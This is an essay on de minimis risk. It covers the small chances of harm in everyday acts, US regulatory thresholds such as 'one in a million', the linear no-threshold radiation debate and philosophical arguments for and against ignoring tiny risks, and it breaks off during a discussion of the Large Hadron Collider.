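# De minimis risk and the small risks people impose on each other

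## The small risks in ordinary acts

Almost everything people do carries some small chance of injuring or killing someone else. Making toast is about as harmless as any act, yet a toaster can start a fire that spreads next door and kills the neighbour. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance of that in the order of one in billions, and he presumes that the neighbour has no right to stop the toast being made. Other everyday acts are less harmless. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, lists driving a car, hosting a barbecue and walking a dog of a "dangerous" breed, and she points out that people mostly do these things for trivial benefits they could easily forgo.

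Philosophers, lawyers and safety regulators have all had to decide how to treat risks this small. One answer is that some risks are *de minimis*, meaning so small that a decision-maker may ignore them or treat them as different in kind from larger ones. But a risk that looks negligible when taken once may still kill people when a million people take it several times a day.

Smith's figure for toast is a sensible guess. *2015–2017 Residential Fire Loss Estimates* (Miller 2020), a staff analysis for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, does not list toasters separately, but it attributes about 40 deaths a year to electric cooking appliances other than ranges, ovens and microwaves. If toasters caused all 40, and Americans make ten billion rounds of toast a year (also a guess), the chance of a death would be four in a billion per round, including deaths among people making their own toast.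 Stoves allow a better estimate. *Home Cooking Fires* (Hall and McGree 2023) puts US deaths from stove fires at 3.1 a year per million households. For a household that cooks once a day, that is about 8.5 chances in a billion each time. Some 45 percent of the people who die in American cooking fires had no part in starting them, so the risk to others is nearly four in a billion, although some of those others live with the cook. One in a billion is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for an ordinary domestic act, though probably too low for a stove and perhaps too high for a toaster.

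### The basic terms

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five technical meanings of "risk", two of which are easy to confuse. Engineers often use the word for the probability of an unwanted event, as when someone puts the risk from a toaster at one in a billion. Professional risk analysts usually mean that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be, which is more clearly called *expected harm*.

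When the harm is death, one can count expected harm in deaths, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person is a billionth of an expected death. This measure is more useful for a whole city's breakfasts than for a single slice of toast. But it doesn't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die from a 1 in 10 chance that ten people will die, since both come to one expected death. In this example, from *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, people who favour precaution would give priority to preventing the larger accident.

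A *risk imposition* is an act that gives another person some probability of harm. The neighbour would have some chance of dying in a fire even if nobody near her owned a toaster, so Smith separates this base-level risk from the risk that the toast-maker imposes, which is the chance that the neighbour dies because of the toast. An imposition is "pure" when no harm or fear comes of it. Smith's example is a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeper's head and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The sleeper never finds out. Nearly every round of toast is also a pure risk imposition. The subject is awkward partly because the two acts have the same formal description, yet hardly anyone would judge them alike.

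Health and safety agencies in the United States measure risk in two ways, which Adler compares in *Against 'Individual Risk'*. *Individual risk* is the extra probability of death that a hazard gives one particular person. *Population risk* is the number of deaths expected among everyone exposed to the hazard. If they all face the same individual risk, the population risk is that risk multiplied by the number of people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dichloromethane, a solvent with many uses. Normal exposure gives the average member of the public about a 4.1 in a million chance each year of dying from cancer caused by the solvent. At that individual risk, we would expect about one death every 2,400 years among a hundred exposed people, and about 410 deaths every year among a hundred million. Adler objects that agencies often set their cut-offs, such as the familiar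 one in a million, by individual risk alone and so ignore how many people a hazard reaches.

The phrase *de minimis* comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law cares not for small things". Lehman and Phelps explain in *De Minimis* that a court applying the maxim refuses to consider trifling matters, and may dismiss a suit for only a nominal sum, such as one dollar. The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham objected to this practice. Courts of equity in his day treated claims of ten pounds or less as trifles and turned them away, but Bentham remarked in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation* that such a sum would feed a family for half a year.

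Bentham's complaint applies to risk too, but extending the maxim from lawsuits to risks also changes what it covers. The dollar is a small loss that has certainly happened, while the fatal fire is an enormous loss that almost certainly will not happen. Hansson notes that a moral theory need not treat a small probability of a sizable harm the same way it treats a small harm. A court's reason for ignoring the dollar is therefore not, by itself, a reason to ignore the risk of the fire.

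### One year in a city of a million

Suppose everyone in a city of a million people does ten things a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone else, and everyone is equally likely to be the victim.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risky acts in a year | 1,000,000 people × 10 acts × 365 days | 3.65 billion |
| Expected deaths in a year (population risk) | 3.65 billion acts × 1 in a billion | 3.65 |
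| One person's risk of death in a year (individual risk) | 3.65 deaths ÷ 1,000,000 people | 3.65 in a million |
| Chance that one act kills one particular stranger | 1 in a billion ÷ 1,000,000 people | 1 in a million billion |

The 3.65 deaths a year is an average, so the actual number will vary. If the acts are independent, the yearly number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. The chance of a year without any deaths is then *e*^(−3.65), or about 2.6 percent. Over a decade the city should expect 36 or 37 deaths, and the chance of having none is practically zero.

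With numbers this large, expected deaths correspond to actual deaths. Hansson gives the example of a region that can expect 400 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Chance plays a part in every accident, but it evens out over many accidents, so if the calculations are right, about a hundred more people will actually die each year if seat belts are optional. He adds that the argument fails for rare or unique decisions, where chance does not even out. One person's decision to make toast one morning is such a case, taken alone, but a decision about all 3.65 billion of the city's acts will almost certainly affect whether somebody dies.

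Whether the city would notice depends on how the deaths happen. People can usually find the cause of a house fire. But if the ten daily acts killed people through exhaust fumes or infections, the 3.65 deaths would go unnoticed among the thousands that a city of this size has every year anyway. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease in populations can reliably detect an increase in a risk only if it is about 10 percent or more, so they can miss real increases that are much smaller.

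The numbers in the example are stipulated, and Burri is suspicious of stipulated risks. In her own example, a dog owner wants to know what danger an hour's walk with a pit bull called Faustus poses to passers-by. Suppose people in the country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year, and 365 serious accidents result. On one common reading of probability, the risk is one in a million. But the owner knows that neither Faustus nor his owner is average, and has no good way to put a number on the difference. The city's one in a billion is likewise an average over careful and careless people, and nobody living there could say how much risk her own toast adds. This is a serious difficulty for any rule that requires each person to keep her own risk below some figure. It has little effect on the total, because if the average is right, the same number of people should die no matter whose acts turn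 out to be the dangerous ones.

The size of the risk also depends on how much conduct one measures at a time. A single act has a one in a billion chance of killing somebody. For one person's acts over a year, the chance adds up to 3.65 in a million, and over eighty years of the same habits it reaches about 1 in 3,400, which no longer seems negligible.

### The problem

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, is allowed to override people's choices only when those choices harm others. How often it could intervene depends on whether a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone counts as harming others.

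If any probability of harm counts, a power meant only for preventing harm covers everything people do, including making toast, driving to work and visiting a friend while nursing a cold. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the paralysis problem. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, says that an unqualified right against such risks would require drastic restrictions on freedom of action. Hansson goes further and says that a strict ban on raising other people's chances of death would make human society impossible. He does not think asking everyone's permission would help, because it would create "a society of stalemates" in which each person could veto another's car or coal fire.

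If small probabilities do not count, the superintelligence has no ground to intervene in any act in the city, even though 3.65 people a year die from these acts. At the same rate, eight billion people would suffer 29,200 deaths a year. Steigleder does not accept this option either, because he holds that an ethics based on rights cannot treat the risks people impose on others as generally insignificant.

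The obvious remedy is a *floor*, a level of imposed risk below which a regulator leaves a choice alone. The regulator has to decide whether the floor applies to each act or to each person's acts over a year. A floor of one in a million per act exempts everything the city's people do, but the same number applied to a year of acts exempts nobody, because everyone's total is 3.65 in a million.

Hansson argues that people cannot keep every uncertainty in mind, so they treat many unlikely events as though they will not happen. He considers this a rational use of limited minds, and he sets aside the question of how a reasoner with unlimited capacities should behave as speculation of "only limited relevance for actual human beings". That question would be relevant to a superintelligence. If it could keep track of a one-in-a-billion risk with almost no effort, saving effort would no longer be much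 of a reason to ignore the risk, and any threshold for ignoring small risks would need another justification.

The question concerns the harm that ordinary choices may do to other people. Harm to oneself raises the separate question of how far anyone may protect a person from herself. A cooking fire can involve both kinds of harm, and more than half of the people who die in American cooking fires had some part in starting them. Threats to humanity as a whole, such as nuclear war, are also outside the question. The city's total is informative because billions of small chances even out over a year, but, as Hansson observes, the risk of nuclear war can't be averaged out in this way.

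## De minimis thresholds in regulation

American regulators have been setting de minimis thresholds for about half a century. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, calls them de minimis tests and defines them broadly. A decision procedure includes such a test if, at some step, the decision-maker has to check whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and the answer makes any difference to her choice. The outcome could be one person's death from cancer, an earthquake of a certain size, or even the truth of a scientific theory. The threshold could be a number or a phrase such as "reasonably certain".

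A threshold can serve three purposes. An agency can use it as the deciding rule, permitting whatever falls below it and banning the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses food additives roughly this way. An agency can also use it as a screen, dropping the risks below it and studying the others further, perhaps by weighing costs against benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screens cancer-causing air pollutants this way. Finally, a threshold can exclude outcomes from a calculation. Engineers who design a levee for the "100-year flood" try to keep a town dry in any flood up to the size that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year, and they ignore anything bigger. The outcomes they ignore need not be remote, since someone who lives behind that levee for thirty years has a 26 percent chance of seeing a bigger flood.

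Analysts have to ignore some possible outcomes. Infinitely many curves could describe how the dose of a chemical relates to cancer, and Adler points out that an analyst with limited mental capacity can consider only a few. He thinks these limits, rather than any ideal moral theory, are the most promising justification for de minimis tests.

### The American figures

Adler lists these thresholds as they stood in 2007:

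| Agency and hazard | Whose risk counts | Threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, cancer-causing air pollutants | The most exposed person | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | The EPA need not consider a stricter emission standard |
| EPA, abandoned waste sites (the Superfund programme) | A person with "reasonable maximum exposure" | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | Nobody has to clean up the site |
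| FDA, some cancer-causing food additives | A consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | The FDA may license the additive |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole working life | 1 in 1,000 | OSHA leaves the chemical alone if the risk is well below this |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor accidents | The average person near a plant | 1 in 2 million a year | The reactor meets the safety goal |

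These tests usually count only the increase in risk. If Jim has a 1 percent chance of cancer without a chemical and a 1.01 percent chance with it, the agency compares the difference, 1 in 10,000, with its threshold.

The air threshold is part of the Clean Air Act, so the EPA cannot change it without Congress. But the agency does not eliminate every risk above it. The National Academies reported in 2004 that, under a policy adopted after a 1987 court decision, the EPA might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person but tries to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The Superfund regulation uses the same two numbers as the ends of an acceptable range. The reactor goal is probably the most likely figure in the table to change, because the NRC is rewriting its regulations under a presidential order.

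OSHA's much looser figure goes back to a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. As *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts, OSHA had been trying to reduce workplace carcinogens as far as technology allowed, and the Court held that it first had to show a significant risk. In the lead opinion's two examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. But at one in a billion per glass, drinking eight glasses a day for seventy years adds up to a risk of about 1 in 4,900, some 200 times what the FDA allows for a food additive.

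In 1986, the NRC set its reactor safety goal at one-tenth of one percent of the risk of prompt death that Americans face from all other accidents, or one in two million per year. Over seventy years, this comes to about 35 in a million, which is less strict than a lifetime threshold of one in a million. Because the goal is relative, it would permit more dangerous reactors if the roads became more dangerous.

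In the imaginary city, each person's yearly risk of 3.65 in a million adds up to about 256 in a million over seventy years. This is seven times the reactor goal and 256 times the FDA's threshold, but only a quarter of OSHA's. Cancer and accidental death are not quite the same harm, but that hardly explains why the thresholds differ so much.

A risk above a de minimis threshold may still be acceptable. The National Academy of Sciences (2004) noted that OSHA standards from the 1980s left workers with cancer risks as high as 39 in 1,000, for the chemical acrylonitrile. OSHA called such risks acceptable but never claimed they were insignificant. Similarly, a patient may accept a serious risk of side effects from a valuable medicine without ignoring that risk.

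### Where "one in a million" came from

The number began as an attempt to define "none." In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids the FDA to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress later made an exception for drugs given to livestock, such as the growth hormone DES, as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. But no test can confirm that meat contains no residue at all. As the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains, an exception that required such a test could never apply. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive the tests should be.

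The one-in-a-million threshold began with two cancer researchers, Mantel and Bryan (1961), who defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million and gave no derivation. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, quotes Nathan Mantel on how he chose the figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The FDA used the same figure in its proposed rule of 1973, but Kelly found that by the final rule of 1977 the agency had changed it to one in a million, a hundred times looser. The toxicologist Joseph Rodricks later credited the change to Peter Barton Hutt of the FDA, "after extensive discussions". The FDA had used the number to define an absence of residue, but other agencies then adopted it for waste sites and factory emissions, where that was not the purpose.

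The origin of the one-in-a-million threshold doesn't make it a bad number. According to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, the average person has roughly a one in a million chance of dying in any given hour, so exposure at the threshold adds about one ordinary hour's risk over a whole lifetime. That is hard to call a serious imposition on any one person. But if all 340 million Americans ran the same risk, about 340 of them would get cancer.

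### Orange No. 17

The FDA later tried to apply its one-in-a-million threshold where Congress had made no exception. A second Delaney Clause, from 1960, forbids the agency to approve any colour additive that it finds "to induce cancer in man or animal". Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes used in lipstick, face powder and other cosmetics, caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime risk to people was at worst one in nine million for the red dye and one in 19 billion for the orange. In August 1986 the FDA approved both dyes and claimed inherent authority to disregard lifetime risks below its threshold.

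The National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986) recommended de minimis policies partly because they let officials be practical about tiny risks without openly trading safety against cost, which some laws forbid.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the FDA had no power to ignore them. The cosmetics industry had pointed out that a person who every 250 days eats one peanut containing the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin runs a one in a million lifetime risk of liver cancer. The dye Orange No. 17 carried one 19,000th of that risk. On Smith's estimate for toast, a lifetime of wearing the dye was about a nineteenth as likely to give the wearer cancer as a single round of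 toast is to kill the neighbour. If all 240 million Americans had worn it, the chance that it would cause even one cancer would have been about 1 in 80.

The same calculation for Red No. 19 gives about 27 cancers, although its risk too was well under the FDA's threshold.

The court relied mainly on the wording of the statute. Congress had told the FDA to weigh factors such as exposure and cumulative effects for every other hazard, but required a ban whenever a dye was found to cause cancer. The bill's history supported this reading. Scientists had asked a House committee to let officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen that were probably harmless, and the committee had refused. The judges thought this rigidity comprehensible, given how much people feared cancer and how little Congress valued dyes. They also recognized that it could lead to greater risk. A manufacturer barred from using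 a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk could legally switch to one that was poisonous in some other way and carried a 1 in 10 million risk.

The court remarked that although courts have often defended the de minimis doctrine as a way to spare agencies effort, the FDA could call this risk trivial only after elaborate animal tests and a full risk assessment. A threshold can still spare people pointless restrictions in such a case, but it saves the regulator much less work if the regulator has to measure each risk before deciding to ignore it.

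The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government had also lost, but it opposed the request in the Justice Department's brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, and the Court declined. The Justice Department (1995) later read the livestock exception just as strictly, advising that the FDA could not declare "no residue" when a test had found one, even if the risk was insignificant. This defeated part of the purpose of the agency's numerical threshold. The Delaney Clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency did not think it causes cancer in humans.

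### Four ways to define a negligible risk

The court had to decide only what Congress meant. The philosopher Martin Peterson asked what could make a risk negligible and considered four definitions. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) review these definitions in *Against the De Minimis Principle* and add their own criticisms.

The simplest definition is a specific number, such as one in a million. Peterson objects that any such number is arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason to ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a percent higher. This is correct, but voting ages are arbitrary too, and people put up with them because they need some line and its exact place matters little. The objection does show that nobody can find the right number by studying risks more closely, so somebody has to choose it, as Mantel did.

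Under another definition, a risk is negligible if scientists could never establish, even afterwards, whether it had done any harm. Hansson gives a good counterexample in which three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of death, but the background risk is different for each.

| Substance | Deaths per 1,000 people without exposure | Deaths per 1,000 people with exposure | What investigators can establish |
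|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 0 | 5 | Which people the substance killed |
| B | 10 | 15 | That it killed about 5 of the 15, but not which 5 |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing, because the increase could be chance |

Each substance kills five people in every thousand. If detectability set the floor, a company could release C but not A, merely because C's deaths occur among many others. A larger study would reduce the role of chance, but researchers would still have to separate the substance's effect from those of differences in diet, smoking and age. C raises deaths by only 5 percent, which is below the 10 percent that Hansson thinks such studies can reliably detect. The floor would also depend on the state of science. If a new method could trace C's victims, C would no longer count as negligible, even though it would be no more dangerous than before.

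Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, preferred to compare artificial risks with natural ones. Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, argues that people have always lived with cosmic rays and similar hazards, and that these cannot have been very harmful, since the species survived. A small addition to them should therefore be acceptable. Howard Adler, his co-author in 1978 and not the legal scholar, suggested a way to put a number on "small": the standard deviation of natural background radiation, about 20 millirem a year. (The millirem is a unit of radiation dose.)

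Peterson replies that some natural risks are not negligible, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. This approach also doesn't help with hazards that have no natural counterpart. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that a risk does not become permissible just because nature already imposes it. Weinberg's appeal to survival also seems too weak, since a species can survive a hazard that kills many of its members. He conceded that any such level would be "somewhat arbitrary".

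Peterson proposes a vague threshold. There is no exact point at which a risk becomes negligible, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some cases are clear. He thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, and vagueness would explain why people keep disagreeing about one in a million. In practice, the EPA's range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million works somewhat like a vague threshold.

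Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even the clear cases depend on how many people bear the risk. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion produces less than a hundredth of an expected death among eight billion people, but would produce a hundred million expected deaths among 10<sup>20</sup>. They conclude that a vague limit would have to vary with the context, which creates further problems about which context to use.

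### Probability or expected harm

All four definitions concern the probability of harm. The risk analyst Joseph Fiksel would instead ignore a risk when its expected harm is low enough. The choice between probability and expected harm makes little difference for a single death, but it matters when one event could kill many people.

A regulator who ignores every probability below one in a million will ignore both a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people. If she instead ignores only risks of less than a millionth of an expected death, she will still ignore the first risk, which amounts to a billionth of an expected death. She will not ignore the second, which amounts to a thousandth of an expected death. That is a thousand times her limit, and the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person.

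Tests based on individual risk also fail to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person from the same chance of killing a million people together. In both cases, each person's risk is one in a billion, far below the FDA's and the EPA's thresholds. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts those thresholds with how government treats its own research. He treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths as equivalent to 100 deaths, and he complains that agencies can take such chances with almost no outside review.

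Expected harm is the better measure for a threshold meant to limit deaths, though it is harder to apply because the regulator must estimate how many people an accident could kill as well as how likely it is. Weinberg suggested a threshold based on probability alone for nuclear accidents. He thought the law might treat a disaster with a probability below one in a billion a year as an act of God, and leave Congress to compensate the victims beyond a set amount. This would change who pays for the disaster without reducing the risk.

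### Radiation and the linear model

The NRC assumes that every dose of radiation carries some risk. Under its *linear no-threshold model*, the chance of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose, so halving the dose halves the risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses a risk of fatal cancer of about 5 percent per 100,000 millirem, so radiation rules can be compared with the thresholds above.

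| Annual dose | Source or rule | Estimated lifetime risk of fatal cancer over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millirem | Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant | 3.5 in 1 million |
| 20 millirem | Weinberg's proposed floor | 700 in 1 million |
| 100 millirem | The NRC's limit for the public | 3,500 in 1 million |

The NRC's limit is the upper bound on acceptable risk, not a de minimis threshold below which risks can be ignored. Even when doses are below the limit, a separate principle has for about fifty years required companies to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA applies in the range between the public limit and the far lower doses that a plant's neighbours actually receive, though it cannot account for the whole gap.

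In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits." Such a limit could set a dose below which the NRC treats radiation as safe. The NRC had turned down a similar request in 2021, when it found no convincing evidence of a harmless dose, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*.

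Critics of the model think such evidence exists. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 10,000 millirem received slowly. They recommended raising the public limit to 500 millirem a year. But under the linear model, 10,000 millirem adds only 0.5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, the same increase as each of Hansson's substances. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, says in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that because about 40 percent of Americans develop cancer anyway, a very small increase is extremely hard to see. The lack of significant results is therefore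 weak evidence for a safe threshold, and also for the linear model, which remains an extrapolation at these doses. The Idaho researchers also cite studies of how cells repair radiation damage, which offer a more direct argument for a threshold.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a proposed overhaul of its radiation protection rules on 15 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the commission considered setting a fixed threshold for a safe dose but rejected the idea for lack of scientific support. It kept the linear model and proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The main dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, though some workers could receive more in special circumstances.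 A "graded approach" would require stronger precautions as workers' doses approached the limits.

Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, compares ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a speed limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, which would leave them unsure whether to drive at 50 miles per hour or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thinks ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to take ever stricter precautions. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, fears that without ALARA companies will lose their incentive to keep protecting workers and the public.

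Nieh's analogy is fair as a complaint about uncertainty. But a regulator who believes the linear model must accept that some people will die from doses within the limit, and ALARA required companies to keep reducing those doses. Without it, the limit would be much more like a de minimis floor, even though the NRC has not found that doses below it are harmless. At the public limit, that floor would be 3,500 times the FDA's one in a million.

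The change is not yet final. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The NRC also plans to raise the small quantities of some radioactive materials that people may own without a licence. *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the proposed rule, which was published on 5 October.

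## Arguments against ignoring risks below a threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a threshold below which risks are ignored. They think that any threshold, whether one in a million or another figure, will either dismiss risks that matter or require more knowledge than anybody has. Most people do ignore small risks in practice. Smith says that he would treat the chance of a fatal car accident as de minimis in an everyday decision, and few drivers would find this odd.

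### A thousand towns

Suppose a country consists of 1,000 towns, each with 10,000 people. Every town council is considering a new pesticide that would give each resident a one in a million chance of dying from it. If one council accepts the pesticide, there is about a 1 percent chance that anyone in that town dies from it. But if every council accepts it, the risk falls on ten million people, and the expected number of deaths is ten. If the residents' risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

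Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument, applied to these towns, runs as follows:

1. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how many people bear it.
2. Anyone who uses a threshold must therefore decide whether to apply it to each town or to the whole country.
3. If each town applies the threshold to itself, every town may ignore the risk.
4. If every town ignores the risk, somebody will almost certainly die.
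5. An almost certain death is not small enough to ignore.
6. The threshold must therefore apply to the whole population over time, and take account of the other risks that people will face.
7. Nobody with limited information and limited mental capacity can assess all of that.

Critics conclude that a threshold is either unacceptable or unusable. Letting officials choose the level would not help, because the same risk would then count as negligible for a town council and serious for the national government.

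The first premise is the point Lundgren and Stefánsson made against Peterson's vague threshold. An agency could reject this premise and consider only individual risk, as the FDA does with food additives. That would avoid any conflict between town and country, since each resident's risk is one in a million in both, but only by ignoring the ten expected deaths. An agency using a threshold based on expected harm, such as Fiksel's, would take into account the difference between 0.01 deaths and ten, so it would have to choose between levels.

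The claim that somebody will almost certainly die holds only if the risks are reasonably independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pesticide is poisonous, and that if it is, it kills one person in 1,000. Each resident's risk is still one in a million and the expected number of deaths is still ten, but now there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that about 10,000 people do. The argument still works, because hardly anyone would call a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths negligible.

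The premise most open to dispute is that nobody can apply a threshold to the whole population. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that a regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider its long-run effects and which other chemicals she and her successors are likely to approve. They suspect that even a perfect reasoner could not do this if the future is not yet settled. The other chemicals certainly matter, because if one chemical at the FDA's threshold would give cancer to about 340 Americans, a thousand would give it to about 340,000.

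But a regulator can do better than the town councils without a complete forecast. If the country wants fewer than 0.1 expected deaths from the pesticide, the regulator can divide that figure by ten million people and require an individual risk below 1 in 100 million. If it expects a hundred similar pesticides and wants the same limit for all of them together, it can require 1 in 10 billion. Even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, the thresholds would still prevent most of the deaths. However, 1 in 10 billion is a tenth of the risk that Smith attributes to a round of toast. Very few pesticides would fall below such a threshold, so the regulator would have to study nearly all of them. Lundgren and Stefánsson therefore seem to overstate the case in calling a global threshold unusable, though it may not help the regulator much.

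Many other rules of choice also give conflicting advice at different levels when trivial harms add up to a significant one, as Stefánsson (2024) acknowledges in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Weighing costs against benefits, however, gives consistent advice in the case of the towns. In one of his examples, Adler values the prevention of an expected death at $6 million, so 0.01 deaths count as a cost of $60,000. If the pesticide is worth $50,000 to each town, every council should refuse it, and so should the national government, which would compare $60 million with $50 million. The answer is the same at both levels because the cost and the benefit both grow a thousandfold, whereas a threshold stays fixed as the risk grows.

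### Aven and Seif's defence

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They observe that the debate has mostly treated risk in terms of probability, and they also consider approaches that define it in terms of uncertainty.

The strength of the evidence for a probability estimate can matter to a regulator, as well as the estimate itself. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate this with two coins. Strong evidence indicates that one is fair, while the other has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The probability of heads is one half for both, but we should be much more confident in that figure for the fair coin. Similarly, one estimate of one in a million may come from decades of records and another from a guess. A cautious regulator could choose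 to ignore a risk only when she has good evidence that it is small.

In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded by clarifying their dilemma about local and global application. Their original article had already dealt with thresholds that vary with the quality of the evidence. They argued that, whatever level of uncertainty the regulator chooses, the same problems arise for the risks she ignores at that level.

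This seems right, because even if the town councils knew for certain that the pesticide's risk was exactly one in a million, the expected number of deaths nationwide would still be ten. Requiring good evidence is worthwhile because it protects people from underestimated risks, but none of the councils has underestimated the risk here. Aven and Seif's appeal to practice is stronger. A rule with theoretical flaws may still work better than the alternatives available to busy officials, and Lundgren and Stefánsson did not set out to study how agencies perform.

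### Two kinds of playground paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson's second argument does not depend on large numbers of people. In it, a risk analyst has to rank two paints for a playground by their health risks alone. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The numbers in the table below only rank the outcomes, so 1 is better than −1 by some unspecified amount.

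| | State 1: no child with the condition comes, dry year | State 2: no child with the condition comes, wet year | State 3: a child with the condition comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint with the chemical | 1 | 1 | −1 |

(The weather is only there to fill out the first two states, which Lundgren and Stefánsson leave undescribed.)

One option *statewise dominates* another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The harmless paint dominates the other because it never does worse, and it does better if a child with the condition comes to the playground. It is therefore the better choice however improbable such a visit is. But an analyst who ignores the third state because it is improbable will see two identical rows and rank the paints equally. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no good rule for handling risk could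 permit this.

One might object that in real life nobody can be certain that one option dominates another, since the harmless paint may have some unknown defect. One reply is that the case is realistic because the analyst is told to compare only known health risks, and two paints could quite plausibly differ in just one of them.

The argument applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. It does not affect a rule that gives small risks less scrutiny, or lets officials skip an expensive study, as long as the risks still count when the options are otherwise equal. It does apply to the levee engineers' practice. Suppose two designs cost the same and both hold back the 100-year flood, but one also holds back the 200-year flood. Engineers who completely ignored floods bigger than the 100-year flood would have no reason to prefer the stronger levee.

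Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, offers two replies for his own version of the principle, which ignores outcomes because they are abnormal rather than improbable. The first is to accept the result and say that if the analyst may legitimately ignore the third state, she may also regard the paints as equivalent. This is consistent, but hard to explain to the child's parents. The second is to break ties. The analyst first compares the options without the small risks. If two come out equally good, she chooses between them by expected utility, with every risk included, and so never chooses a dominated option.

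Breaking ties solves the problem of dominance only because the paints are equal in every other way. If the harmless paint costs one cent more, there is no longer a tie, and an analyst who ignores the risk will choose the paint with the chemical. If that paint has a one in a million chance of killing a child, then at $6 million per death, removing the risk is worth $6, and saving the cent would be foolish. Lundgren and Stefánsson, following a 1986 analysis by Mumpower, make the same general complaint that a tiny risk can be worth removing if removing it is cheap enough.

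### Sharp and vague thresholds

A sharp threshold can also make a trivial difference decisive. Stefánsson discusses the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics, including the German biochemistry professor Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed lawsuits against the project. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but he doubts anyone could have been 100 percent certain it was safe.

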